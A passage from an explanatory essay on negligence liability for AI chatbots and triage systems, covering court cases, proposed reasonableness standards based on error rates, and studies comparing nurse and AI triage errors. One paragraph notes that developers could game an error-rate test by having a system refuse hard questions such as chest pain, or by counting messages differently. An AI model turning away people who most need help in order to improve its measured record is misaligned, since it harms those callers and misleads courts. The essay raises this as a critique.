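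The taskforce's statement, which isn't binding, is the fullest attempt so far to apply English negligence law to AI. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that the team had deliberately avoided saying what the law should be. The statement concludes that negligence can apply to AI failures, but acknowledges that English courts don't appear to have applied it to any yet.

In deciding whether a company owes a duty of care, the taskforce considers how close the company is to the use that caused the harm. Whittaker, who belonged to the statement's expert group, summarises the result in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* A careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of an application built for a narrow purpose. The developer of a general model is usually not liable for uses it could not foresee, and is also unlikely to be liable for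 uses that were insufficiently tested. Presumably the business that chose such a use should have tested it.

The taskforce's example of a narrow application is software that reads medical scans. The software's developer may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to spot. The same reasoning would be hard for System A's developer to avoid, because System A's callers are much worse than radiologists at spotting medical errors.

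A&O Shearman notes that a developer that has already sent out updates to deal with risks may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care. Taken alone, this would give developers a reason not to fix their software. The firm thinks other pressures outweigh that reason, because failing to update could itself be careless if a duty exists anyway, and unrepaired software is more likely to hurt somebody.

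The taskforce's analysis of false statements focuses on whose behalf the chatbot was speaking. A court would probably treat answers from a chatbot on a business's website as the business's own, much as Rivers did. The developer of the underlying model is unlikely to count as the maker of the statement. If a provider clearly labels answers as AI-generated and explains that nobody reviews them, a court may be less likely to attribute those answers to the provider. But the provider could still have made an implied claim about how well it had tested the system.

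This leaves a gap for people who use a general chatbot directly. Someone who asks one about a pension rule and loses money on a false answer may find that, legally, no company made the statement. An article in Counsel, a magazine for barristers, suggests that if a company markets its chatbot as an "intelligent assistant", its duty could cover information and advice of the standard expected from a human secretary. According to the article, defining the duty by contract terms and fixed warnings alone would be too limited. The argument is attractive because the company chose the comparison itself in its advertising. However, no English court has yet adopted it for a chatbot, and the standard expected of a secretary is modest for pension advice.

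Disclaimers have less effect when somebody is physically hurt. English legislation prevents a business from using a contract term or notice to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. System A's developer couldn't escape such liability by printing "not medical advice" under every answer. The disclaimer might still affect whether a caller's reliance was reasonable, especially if it appeared next to an instruction to call an ambulance for breathlessness.

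The taskforce also considers careless users. Contributory negligence is a partial defence that reduces damages when the claimant's own fault contributed to the harm. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports the taskforce's example of a driver who follows an AI system's route despite knowing that it has serious hazards and that another route avoids them. The taskforce expects the defence to come up more often in commercial disputes, for instance when a business ignores the instructions or keeps using the system after the first errors appear.

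The formula applies to users as well as companies. Hand used it in a similar way in the barge case, where the owner whose attendant had gone ashore was also claiming compensation. Following a link takes a minute, and Moffatt had several hundred dollars at stake, so checking would have been worthwhile even if the chatbot were wrong only once in a few hundred answers. Rivers didn't expect Moffatt to check, because a customer had no reason to suspect the chatbot. That argument gets weaker as people learn that chatbots make things up. A company might welcome this, since it could then cite its own bad record against the people who believed the chatbot.

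### Walters v. OpenAI

American courts have considered a developer's care mostly in defamation cases, where the injured person is the subject of the false statement rather than its reader. A private individual who sues for defamation generally has to prove at least negligence, while a public figure has to prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

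In 2023 a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation. ChatGPT falsely told him that the suit accused Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company on 19 May 2025 without a trial. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the order at length.

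Disclaimers were central to the first ground. A statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact. OpenAI had repeatedly warned users about inaccurate output. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, ChatGPT had also told Riehl that it couldn't open the link he gave it and had no information about the period when the complaint was filed. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes invented things, and within 90 minutes he knew it had done so here. Cason held that a reasonable user in Riehl's position would not have believed the accusation without trying to verify it.

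Goldman points out that if disclaimers alone are enough to defeat a claim, no lawsuit of this kind can succeed. The ruling supports a narrower reading, since Cason relied on what Riehl knew and had seen. A reader who had never caught ChatGPT in a mistake and got no warning about the missing document would be in a different position.

Her second ground matters more for the standard of care. Walters had offered no evidence of the procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used, or that OpenAI had fallen short of them. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts against such errors were "industry-leading", and Walters didn't challenge this. He argued instead that OpenAI was careless to release ChatGPT at all, knowing it would produce falsehoods. Cason replied that a publisher isn't negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". Otherwise a developer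 would be liable for every error its language model made, however careful the developer was, and that would be strict liability.

She was right about this. Anyone who opens a hospital knows that its nurses will make mistakes, and nobody thinks opening it is careless. But Walters could have made a better negligence argument. According to AEI, ChatGPT told a user that it could not read a document and then supplied a summary of it. An expert could have suggested that OpenAI make the system stop at that point, and estimated what the change would cost and how many false accusations it would prevent. The change may have been harder than it sounds, but Hand's formula requires estimates like these, and Walters provided none.

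Goldman also worries about comparing a company's care with industry practice. OpenAI is so large that it practically sets the industry's standard, so it will nearly always meet that standard, while smaller developers may not. *The T.J. Hooper* gives claimants a partial answer, because it lets a judge find even the leading company's practice inadequate. But claimants would still need an expert who is willing to testify to that and can stand up to OpenAI's own expert.

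Cason also ruled against Walters on the remaining issues. She found that he was a public figure and that there was no actual malice, and he had admitted that he suffered no actual damage. One trial judge's ruling on such a weak case can't settle much about the claims of people whom a false answer has harmed.

### Wolf River and the other cases against Google

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has a much stronger claim that it suffered damage. It noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that former customers said they had backed out after reading in Google search results that Wolf River had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued the company. Wolf River blamed Google's AI and sued Google in March 2025.

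If Wolf River is right, customers believed a false answer and acted on it. It therefore seems much harder to argue here than in Walters's case that no reasonable reader would take such answers as fact. Wolf River puts its 2024 losses at $24.7 million.

The litigation so far has been about which court should hear the case. Google moved it to federal court, but in January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan ruled that the company had acted too late and sent it back to Minnesota state court, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) explains. A letter served with the complaint in March 2025 had already stated the $24.7 million figure. Bryan's ruling did not address whether Google had been careless.

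Two other claimants have got past Google's early attempts to end their cases. In July 2026 Google failed to end a defamation suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). In September a federal judge in Illinois let part of a claim by James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, go ahead. Keene alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women and attributed the life sentence to a Wikipedia article that contained no such claim.

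Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Keene's October complaint alleges that false statements continued until at least late September 2026, long after he had told Google about them. This could be important for negligence. Once someone reports a false statement, the developer knows which person and which falsehood to guard against, instead of having to guard against false statements about anybody in the world. The chance of a repeat is then higher, and a precaution aimed at that one error should be far less burdensome. If Keene proves that he told Google and it did little, he won't need to argue that releasing AI Overviews was careless. Google may answer that it tried and that the system produced the accusation again in different words, and a court would then have to consider how hard such errors are to suppress.

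German courts have gone further against the companies, though in a different way. On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court ruled against Google in a case concerning two publishers from a Munich media group. The ruling, which Schneier discusses, became widely known in June. UTS (2026), an Australian university, explains that when people searched for the publishers and accepted Google's suggestion to add the word "scam", an AI summary wrongly linked the publishers to scams. The court temporarily prohibited Google from repeating the claims. Security Management adds that the judges denied the summary free-speech protection because an algorithm produced it.

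The ruling had precedents. In 2024 a court in Kiel held a business information portal responsible after its software wrongly announced that a company faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against Elon Musk's xAI over a false statement by its chatbot Grok about how the campaign group Campact was funded.

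None of this shows that Google or xAI was careless. In German law, a person can generally get an order to stop an unlawful false statement without proving fault, while a claim for damages normally requires it. The Munich court could therefore rule against Google without examining how Google tests its summaries. *Google to challenge German ruling* (Foo, 2026) reports that Google is appealing. The company has responded publicly that the overwhelming majority of its AI Overviews are accurate. That may well be true, and it would be relevant to a claim that Google had released a careless product, but it doesn't help a publisher when a summary falsely calls it a scam.

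In England, the first question would be whether the company published the statement. Mishcon de Reya explains that the taskforce would treat a company as a publisher if it participated in the publication or authorised it. This is more likely if employees review the output first, or if the company deliberately uses AI to publish to the public in the course of business. As with software updates, taking more care could count against a company, because checking its chatbot's statements about real people may make it their publisher, while a company that never checks can say it had no part in them.

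### Errors that care cannot remove

With the $1 million fix, System A would still harm 200 callers a year, at a cost of $4 million. If every further precaution costs more than the harm it would prevent, the developer has done all that negligence law requires, and those 200 people bear their own losses. Lavy told the Law Gazette that this "liability gap" had come up in the taskforce's consultation, but he called it more theoretical than real. The reason the Law Gazette gives, that courts have found ways to handle difficult questions of causation, doesn't help someone whose injury involved no carelessness by anyone.

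The best reply is that negligence law treats human advisers the same way. The 3,000 callers a year whom competent nursing fails to protect also receive no compensation. Making only the AI developer pay for unavoidable errors could also lead hospitals to choose the more dangerous option. For the same 100,000 callers, nurses would make about 500 harmful errors. The 125 that fell below competent practice would create a liability of $2.5 million. The repaired System A would make only 200 harmful errors, but its developer would owe $4 million if it had to pay for all of them.

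This is a good argument for not changing the total amount of compensation, but it is less persuasive when one considers which callers receive none. A competent nurse would have avoided 250 of System A's original 300 errors. Even if all 100 errors that the fix prevents are among those 250, 150 of the remaining 200 callers would have been safe with a competent nurse. If a nurse had given any of those 150 the same answer, the caller would have had a good claim against her or her employer. The caller has no claim against System A's developer, because the developer was careful.

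Defenders of a negligence standard can add that fewer errors are unavoidable as time passes. Once a better test or a cheaper safeguard exists, a developer that ignores it becomes careless, and its callers can recover their losses. But somebody has to find out that the safeguard existed and what it would have cost, and most of that information is in the developer's files. A caller who lost $20,000 could easily spend more than that on the expert evidence that Walters didn't have.

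## Reasonableness tests that compare a system's error rate with people's

Some legal scholars propose that courts judge an AI system much as they would judge a person doing the same job, however carefully the developer built and tested it. Injured callers would not have to search through the developer's files, and the developer would still pay any damages. The scholars disagree about whether a court should look at the answer that caused the injury, the system's error rate, or both.

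### Negligence for systems that are safer than people

Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, compares three crane accidents. In the first, the operator misjudges where to set down a steel frame and drops it on a passer-by, so the operator is liable in negligence. In the second, the operator does everything right but the crane is flawed and tips over, so its manufacturer is strictly liable. In the third, a computer runs the crane and drops the frame in the wrong place. Courts would now treat this accident like the second, so a company that replaces people with safer machines moves from negligence to strict liability, which discourages it from making the change. Abbott thinks the third accident is more like the first, because the computer was doing the operator's job.

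Abbott would move such cases into negligence, in three steps:

1. The supplier must show that its system is, more likely than not, safer on average than a person at a task that a person could reasonably do. Driving a taxi is such a task. Nobody could stand in for the taxi's engine, so a faulty engine stays under strict liability.
2. The claimant can dispute the figures. If Tesla predicted one death per 200 million miles and the claimant shows that its cars actually killed someone every 50 million, strict liability returns.
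3. If the supplier's figures hold up, the claimant must show that the system's act was negligent by the standard of a reasonable person. The quality of the design is irrelevant at this step.

Abbott considered accepting a supplier's honest belief that its system was safe, but rejected the idea because suppliers would then have less reason to monitor their products after release.

In the invented example, System A qualifies for the negligence rule because its error rate is 0.3%, below the nurses' 0.5%. A competent nurse would have avoided 250 of its 300 harmful errors, so those 250 callers win their claims and the developer owes $5 million. Under strict liability the developer would owe $6 million, so being safer than the nurses saves it only $1 million.

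The $1 million fix doesn't end the developer's liability either, because at least 150 callers can still sue. Under ordinary negligence, those callers would get nothing if the developer had been careful. Abbott wanted to reduce liability for makers of driverless cars, who already face strict liability because a car is a product. But a court may decide that an AI answer isn't a product, in which case the same proposal would increase a chatbot developer's liability.

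The comparison with people also needs to be more precise. Abbott sometimes describes a system that is safer than a reasonable person and sometimes one that is safer on average than a person. If every nurse in the example were competent, the nurses would make 3,000 harmful errors instead of 4,000, a rate of 0.375%. A system with a 0.4% rate would be safer than the nurses who actually answer the phones but more dangerous than competent ones.

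### People judged against machines

Abbott would also have courts judge a human defendant by what a computer would have done, once computers are safer than people and practical to use in their place. Suppose a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of a car travelling at 40 miles per hour. If the same model under automated control stops in about 100 feet, a human driver who hits the child would be liable, even if no human could have stopped in time.

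Abbott's proposal sounds harsh, but negligence law already holds some people liable even when they did their best. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case from 1837, the defendant built a haystack near his neighbour's property and ignored repeated warnings that it was a fire hazard. His lawyers argued that the court should make allowance for his limited intelligence, and the court refused. Abbott would likewise make no allowance for the limits of everyone whom a machine can outperform.

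The claimant would have to prove that a computer could have done the task and that the defendant could practicably have used one. A court would keep the human standard if no suitable system existed at the time, the defendant couldn't get one, it cost too much, or there was an overriding reason to use a person, such as a regulation requiring it.

With the nurses' 800,000 callers, System A would make about 2,400 harmful errors, assuming similar complaints, compared with the nurses' 4,000. It would have avoided at least 1,600 of the nurses' errors, even if all of its own fell on callers the nurses also failed. The nurse lines now owe $20 million a year for the 1,000 errors that fell below competent practice. They would owe at least $32 million if judged against System A and at least $48 million if judged against System B. Abbott leaves open whether the "reasonable computer" should be the customary,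 the average or the safest one, and here choosing System B over System A would raise the minimum owed by $16 million a year.

Abbott argues that courts should compare how the driver and the computer would have handled the conditions of the accident. He rejects a simpler rule, under which it is unreasonable to drive at all when a machine is safer overall. In his example, a self-driving car is ten times safer than a person in general but only half as safe on ice, and a driver skids on black ice and crashes. Under the simpler rule, she would be liable for deciding to drive, even though a human was the better choice in those conditions. Under Abbott's comparison, she isn't liable, because the computer would have crashed too.

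*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) points out that a single standard would in effect make people strictly liable as machines improve, and that in some fields it might eliminate jobs without making anyone safer. Abbott accepts strict liability for people. He argues that they could still drive at their own risk, and that it makes no difference to a pedestrian whether a person or a computer ran him over. That reply works less well for nurse lines, because if the extra liability closes them, callers lose the people who would have caught System A's strangest mistakes.

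Courts would eventually compare automated systems with one another in the same way. If an automated Audi hit a child, a court could consider how quickly automated Volvos stop.

### The combined error rate

Diamantis considers people too low a standard for machines that can and should outperform them. But comparing AI systems only with one another is often impossible, because many activities have too few of them to supply a meaningful average. The mixed standard therefore counts everyone who does the task. System *i* is negligent if

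eᵢ / nᵢ > (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)

Here *e* is the number of injuries that each person or system causes, *n* is the number of times each does the task, and *k* is the number of people and systems doing it. The right-hand side is the combined rate, which pools all their work, so large providers count for more than small ones.

In the example, the combined rate starts at 4,500 errors in 1,000,000 enquiries, or 0.45%, and System A passes easily. System B then grows to handle 800,000 enquiries, while the nurses still handle 100,000.

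| Who answers | Enquiries at first | Harmful errors | Enquiries later | Harmful errors | Error rate (both periods) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse phone lines | 800,000 | 4,000 | 100,000 | 500 | 0.5% |
| System A | 100,000 | 300 | 100,000 | 300 | 0.3% |
| System B | 100,000 | 200 | 800,000 | 1,600 | 0.2% |
| Everyone together | 1,000,000 | 4,500 | 1,000,000 | 2,400 | 0.45%, then 0.24% |

System A now fails, although nobody has changed it and it harms no more people than before.

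Claimants normally have to prove negligence, so an injured caller would presumably need evidence of System A's rate and the combined rate, and proof that the answer caused her injury. She wouldn't need to know how the developer did its testing. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, Diamantis expects the rule to come from state legislation, partly because the states already collect much of the data. That is sensible for car crashes, but no comparable count exists of people who stayed at home on a chatbot's advice.

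Under this test, a developer is liable for all of its system's errors or for none of them. At first System A's developer owes nothing, so the test gives it no reason to pay for the $1 million fix, even though the fix would prevent $2 million of harm and leaving it out is negligent under Learned Hand's formula. Later the developer owes all 300 callers a total of $6 million, but it can avoid owing anything by reducing its errors to 233. It would then be worth paying almost $6 million to prevent 67 errors that cause $1.34 million of harm.

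The test's dependence on other providers has stranger effects at the extremes. If System B took over every call, its own rate would be the combined rate, and it could never fail however dangerous it became. If only Systems A and B were left, the worse of them would always fail, even if both were a hundred times safer than any nurse. (Counting a system's own record in the average doesn't otherwise affect the outcome. Anyone who is worse than the average of the whole group is also worse than the average of the others.)

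Diamantis argues that the test would lead companies to release every system that makes people safer overall, and no others. This is roughly right when nearly everyone doing the job is human, but it stops being true as AI systems spread. Suppose a new system with an error rate of 0.46% takes 100,000 callers from the nurses at the start of the example. Total harmful errors fall from 4,500 to 4,460, yet the system fails the test because Systems A and B have already brought the combined rate below 0.45%. A system with a 0.44% rate that took callers from System B would pass but make people less safe. Whether a new system improves safety depends on whose callers it takes, which the combined rate doesn't show.

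A developer also can't know the combined rate in advance. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?*, an article about self-driving cars, argues that it is unfair to supply a standard only after something has gone wrong, and that machines need guidance about reasonable behaviour beforehand. A legislature could solve much of this problem by publishing each year's combined rate and applying it to the following year. System A's developer would then have time to buy the fix.

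### The reasonable algorithm

The legal scholar Karni Chagal-Feferkorn starts from a problem close to Abbott's. A patient can get the same wrong diagnosis from a doctor or an algorithm, but quite different liability rules apply. She proposes a "reasonable algorithm" standard, modeled on the reasonable person and the reasonable professional.

In *Am I an Algorithm or a Product?*, Chagal-Feferkorn (2019) applies the reasonableness standard only to algorithms that replace professional judgment and leaves the rest to the usual product rules. To tell the two kinds apart, she looks at the stages of a decision, including gathering information, analysing it and choosing what to do. She prefers this to asking how autonomous the algorithm is, since autonomy takes many forms. System A collects symptoms, assesses them and tells the caller what to do, so the standard would probably apply to it.

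A reasonableness standard for algorithms is harder to apply than to propose. Chagal-Feferkorn (2021), in *How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?*, observes that several scholars had proposed one without explaining how a court would use it. Her version accounts for the differences between human and algorithmic decision-making, and is meant to promote safety and compensation without discouraging the development of useful technology.

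Allowing for those differences could help either side. A nurse on the phone can hear a caller gasping, but a system that reads typed messages can't. A court could excuse System A for missing the breathlessness, or it could say that a reasonable algorithm would always ask about breathing because it can't hear. The second view seems better, because the developer knows about the limitation in advance and the caller probably doesn't. For the same reason, a system that can store every emergency guideline should be excused less readily than a tired nurse for overlooking one.

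If Chagal-Feferkorn's standard followed the usual burden of proof in negligence, the claimant would have to show that a reasonable algorithm would have answered differently. The claimant could do so with an expert's opinion of that single conversation, without knowing any error rate.

### Easy callers, hard callers and the same activity

Comparing error rates requires deciding what counts as the same activity. Diamantis proposes accidents per mile for cars, but a mile on an empty motorway is much easier to drive than a mile through a city centre. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* stresses how hard it is to build a like-for-like human baseline.

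Advice is at least as varied. Suppose people with alarming symptoms prefer to speak to a nurse, while people with minor ones type them into System A. The totals in the example could then break down like this:

| Type of complaint | Nurses' enquiries | Nurses' errors | System A's enquiries | System A's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to judge, such as chest pain | 400,000 | 3,600 (0.9%) | 10,000 | 120 (1.2%) |
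| Easy to judge, such as a rash | 400,000 | 400 (0.1%) | 90,000 | 180 (0.2%) |
| All | 800,000 | 4,000 (0.5%) | 100,000 | 300 (0.3%) |

System A is now worse than the nurses at both kinds of complaint but still has the better overall rate, an example of Simpson's paradox. The nurses would have made only 180 harmful errors with System A's callers. But a court that looked only at the totals would pass System A as the safer adviser under both Abbott's threshold and Diamantis's formula.

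A court can correct for this by comparing System A's 300 errors with the 180 that nurses would have made with the same callers. That requires someone to sort the callers into easy and hard, and the parties will dispute the sorting. Without a correction, a system that refused every question about chest pain would have a lower error rate, so developers would have a reason to turn away the people who most need help.

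The error rate also depends on the unit of counting. Ten messages between a caller and a chatbot about one headache could count as one enquiry or as ten. If each message counts, a developer can cut the system's error rate by making it ask more questions, without changing how many people it harms.

### Few recorded injuries

Serious injuries are rare, so a new system's record may mostly reflect luck. A system that has answered 1,000 people must have made no more than 4 harmful errors to beat the original combined rate of 0.45%. If its true rate is 0.3%, like System A's, it has almost a one-in-five chance of making 5 or more and failing. A system with a true rate of 0.6%, which is worse than the nurses' rate, has more than a one-in-four chance of passing.

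Deaths are even rarer. Suppose Tesla's prediction in Abbott's example is exactly right, and its cars kill one person per 200 million miles on average. There is still about a 22% chance that they will kill someone within the first 50 million miles, and the claimant's figures would then make the prediction look wrong.

Abbott acknowledges that suppliers have an incentive to exaggerate safety, that good research sometimes fails to predict what happens in practice, and that data collected after release can be limited or skewed. He answers that adversarial litigation is well suited to settling such disputes, and that claimants' lawyers are better watchdogs than suppliers. This would be convincing in a case against a carmaker with thousands of recorded crashes, but less so for a caller with $20,000 at stake, who would be arguing about statistics that only the developer holds.

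Abbott's proposal rightly makes the supplier bear the uncertainty, because the supplier has to prove that its system is safer. If there is too little data to prove this, strict liability remains. Under Diamantis's test, if the claimant has the burden of proof, too little data protects the developer, and so do unreported injuries. A system with a true rate of 0.6% appears to have a rate of 0.3% if half the people it harms never tell anyone. Courts would need to know how researchers measured each rate before relying on it.

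### A terrible answer from a system with a good average

Suppose the woman who typed that she was coughing up blood and couldn't breathe was told to take cough syrup by System A, when its error rate was 0.3% and the combined rate was 0.45%. Under Diamantis's test, she would get no compensation. Corporate Crime Reporter asked Diamantis whether a company would escape liability even if its self-driving car malfunctioned and killed someone. Diamantis confirmed that it would if the AI caused fewer accidents than the current baseline.

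If System A gives the same answer after System B has grown, she wins, and so do the 50 callers whom a competent nurse would also have failed. Whether she gets compensation depends on how many people used a competitor's product, which has nothing to do with what System A told her.

Diamantis replies that a negligence standard should make people safer overall, and that a company has a reason to release systems that beat the baseline if it knows it will pay nothing when they do. On this view, leaving some injuries uncompensated is acceptable because fewer people are injured. The woman could reasonably answer that the company can afford to pay her, and that having to pay wouldn't necessarily have kept a safer system off the market. Abbott's rule would make the developer pay the 250 callers whom a competent nurse would have protected, but would relieve it of the other 50 claims.

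Abbott uses the average only to decide whether the negligence rule applies. If a self-driving car is safer overall but worse at avoiding white cars, the negligence rule still applies when it hits one, provided that those collisions aren't unusually harmful. If diagnostic software beats doctors in general but is poor at spotting lung cancer, its supplier will probably be liable for missing a tumour that a doctor should have found. The woman would therefore win, since any competent nurse would have sent her to hospital. This is the main advantage of Abbott's proposal over Diamantis's.

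The advantage may disappear once courts compare machines with other machines, because she would then have to show that a reasonable computer would have recognised the emergency. If several systems missed the same kind of emergency, the court might excuse all of them for a mistake no nurse would make. A court could avoid this by keeping the human standard as a minimum.

An average can also hide a group of people who are worse off. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* warns that total risk can fall while some of it moves from one group to another. If System A often misunderstood people writing in a second language, it could still beat the combined rate every year, even though those people would have been safer with a nurse. Separate rates for each group would reveal the problem but make the small numbers even smaller.

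Rane argues that the type of mistake matters as well as the number, and suggests asking whether people could understand a mistake, work around it and limit the damage. These questions would usefully supplement any test based on error rates. For example, a caller may well notice that a chatbot has confused two brands of painkiller, but someone who can't breathe would struggle to notice that the advice to take cough syrup is absurd.

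### Whether a rate can show fault in a single case

An error rate can't show whether anyone was careless in a single case. A surgeon with the best record in the country is still liable for operating on the wrong leg, and even the worst surgeon in the hospital does most operations properly.

The reasonable person is also not the average person, who in Rane's example occasionally texts while driving. Sheppard (2021), in *The Reasonableness Machine*, calls it a fringe view that "reasonable" means "average", and thinks this view tempts supporters of automation because it is easy to apply. In the nurse example, the combined rate includes the 1,000 errors that nurses made through poor practice, which makes it easier for a careless developer to pass.

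The best defence of Diamantis's position is that a machine has no equivalent of the surgeon's lapse. A nurse who gives a terrible answer at 4 a.m. may have been inattentive, and the law can require her to take more care. System A's answer to the woman with the cough didn't come from a lapse in attention. The human decision behind it was to release the system, which affected all 100,000 callers. The developer couldn't have known about her when it made that decision, but it could have estimated an error rate. If the fault lies in releasing a dangerous system, that rate is the right kind of evidence.

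This defence is largely correct about the release. But the developer also decides whether to buy the $1 million fix, and under Hand's formula the nurses' error rate is irrelevant to that decision. A developer can be right to release a system that beats the combined rate and still be careless in leaving out a cheap improvement.

Courts also sometimes deal with a single shocking error by inferring negligence from the accident itself, when it is of a kind that doesn't normally happen without carelessness, such as a barrel falling out of a warehouse window onto a pedestrian. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". Casey (2020), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, disputes the common view that robots pose formidable problems for existing negligence law, and applies this kind of inference to them. The woman with the cough could show the court System A's answer, and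 in practice the developer would then have to explain it.

The inference would spare her the argument about rates, but it is weaker against System A's developer than it would be against a nurse. No competent nurse would have recommended cough syrup, so carelessness would be the obvious explanation if a nurse had done it. Language models sometimes make bizarre mistakes even after careful testing. Under Abbott's rule this difference wouldn't matter, because the court would be judging the answer and not the developer. Under ordinary negligence the developer could still win by showing the court its tests, though it would have to produce that evidence from its own files.

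## How AI and human error rates are measured

Abbott's threshold and Diamantis's formula both require an error rate for the AI system and one for people. Researchers have published many of both, but seldom for the same cases. Human error rates for telephone advice alone range from under 2% to over 40%, depending on which callers the researchers counted and how.

### What a fair comparison needs

A hospital comparing System A with its nurses should give both the same cases, so that neither gets easier ones. Doctors should agree on the right answer to each case beforehand. Some of the test callers should be ordinary people describing symptoms in their own words, because the writer of an exam question has already picked out the facts that matter.

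The hospital should also count missed dangers and false alarms separately. Triage means deciding how urgently somebody needs care. Under-triage rates a case as less urgent than it is, over-triage rates it as more urgent, and an adviser can nearly always reduce one by doing more of the other. In *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025) followed 98,946 calls to England's 111 phone line. A call handler without medical training assessed each caller first, and then a clinician, usually a nurse, reassessed them. The handlers missed fewer urgent cases than the clinicians by rating more callers as urgent. Of the people who went to an emergency department within a day, the handlers had rated 93.5% as needing care within six hours, and the clinicians 80.4%. Of the people whom the handlers rated as needing care within two hours,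 21% went to an emergency department, compared with 46% for the clinicians.

Judging which group did better requires deciding how bad each kind of error is. Suppose one adviser makes 2 misses and 100 false alarms per 1,000 callers, and another makes 4 misses and 10 false alarms. If a miss does as much harm as 50 false alarms, the first adviser is slightly better (200 points of harm against 210). If it does as much harm as 40, the second is slightly better (170 against 180). Publishing both counts lets readers choose their own weight. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) reported both kinds of error for physicians and language models on the same cases. The physicians had low rates of both harm and needless escalation, while most of the models escalated more often. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which were old by then.

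### Why rare errors need so many cases

If the nurses as a group and System A each handled 1,000 callers in the invented example, the nurses would make about 5 harmful errors and System A about 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance alone.

For rare errors, the number of cases each side needs is roughly

n = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 7.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. For the nurses and System A, n is about 15,700. The test should then find about 78 errors against 47. The difference of 31 is 2.8 times the typical chance variation, which is √(78 + 47), or about 11.

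| Error rates to tell apart | Cases needed on each side |
|---|---|
| 5% and 3% | about 1,600 |
| 0.5% and 0.3% (nurses and System A) | about 15,700 |
| 0.3% and 0.2% (Systems A and B) | about 39,000 |
| 0.05% and 0.03% | about 157,000 |

If AI and human errors both became ten times rarer, a test would need ten times as many cases to show which is safer.

The formula assumes that cases are independent, so a chatbot's answers to 16 versions of one question don't count as 16 separate tests. Even a system that gets all 300 of 300 independent cases right could still have a true error rate of nearly 1%.

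### How often nurses and doctors get it wrong

Sexton and colleagues found potential under-triage in 1.7% of all calls, meaning that a clinician rated the caller as able to wait more than six hours and the caller then needed very urgent care or a hospital bed within a day. That rate includes callers with minor complaints such as a sore throat. Among the 3,003 patients whom emergency staff rated as needing very urgent care or immediate resuscitation, the clinicians had under-triaged 16.4%. Not all of these were errors, because some callers will have got worse after the call. The records also leave out cases where a caller was in danger but never went to hospital.

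In *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, a panel of 24 physicians assessed 1,294 recorded Danish calls from 2016. They found clinically relevant under-triage in 3.7% of the nurses' calls and 7.3% of the general practitioners'. The nurses had decision-support software, which may explain part of the difference. They also over-triaged 9.1% of callers.

Tests with undercover callers give much worse figures. *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling* used trained actors to phone 17 Dutch out-of-hours centres, none of which detected them. Staff underestimated the urgency in 41% of calls and overestimated it in 1%. The cases were of low or moderate urgency, and according to the study, staff usually do much better with obvious emergencies. A review, *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care*, cites pooled evidence that telephone triage was safe for 97% of all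 patients, 89% of those with urgent problems, and only 46% in high-risk groups.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites an estimate by Singh and colleagues that 5.08% of American outpatients, or about 12 million adults a year, experience a diagnostic error.

Clinicians also vary widely around the average. In the English data, among patients who ended up in hospital, the odds of potential under-triage were about 16 times as high for clinicians at one end of the range as for those at the other. That range leaves out the most extreme 5% and adjusts for the callers' symptoms and age. A chatbot that matched the average nurse would therefore be much safer than some nurses and much more dangerous than others.

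### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published the best-known test of it the following month. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, with and without findings such as blood tests, and varied each of the 60 resulting vignettes in 16 ways. Some variants changed the patient's race or sex, for example, or added a relative who played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to answer each of the 960 prompts with one of four letters:

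- **A:** stay at home and keep watch
- **B:** see a doctor within weeks
- **C:** see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- **D:** go to the emergency department now

Three physicians set the correct answers. ChatGPT Health under-triaged clear emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), choosing C instead of D. It over-triaged complaints that needed no doctor in 83 of 128 responses, but sent none of those patients to an emergency department.

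The 52% miss rate, which got most of the attention, is much less reliable than it looks. All 64 responses were to four vignettes about two illnesses, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In an extra test of strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other textbook emergencies, ChatGPT Health made no such error in 128 responses. The study didn't test any nurses or doctors on the vignettes other than those who set the correct answers, so it has no human error rate for comparison.

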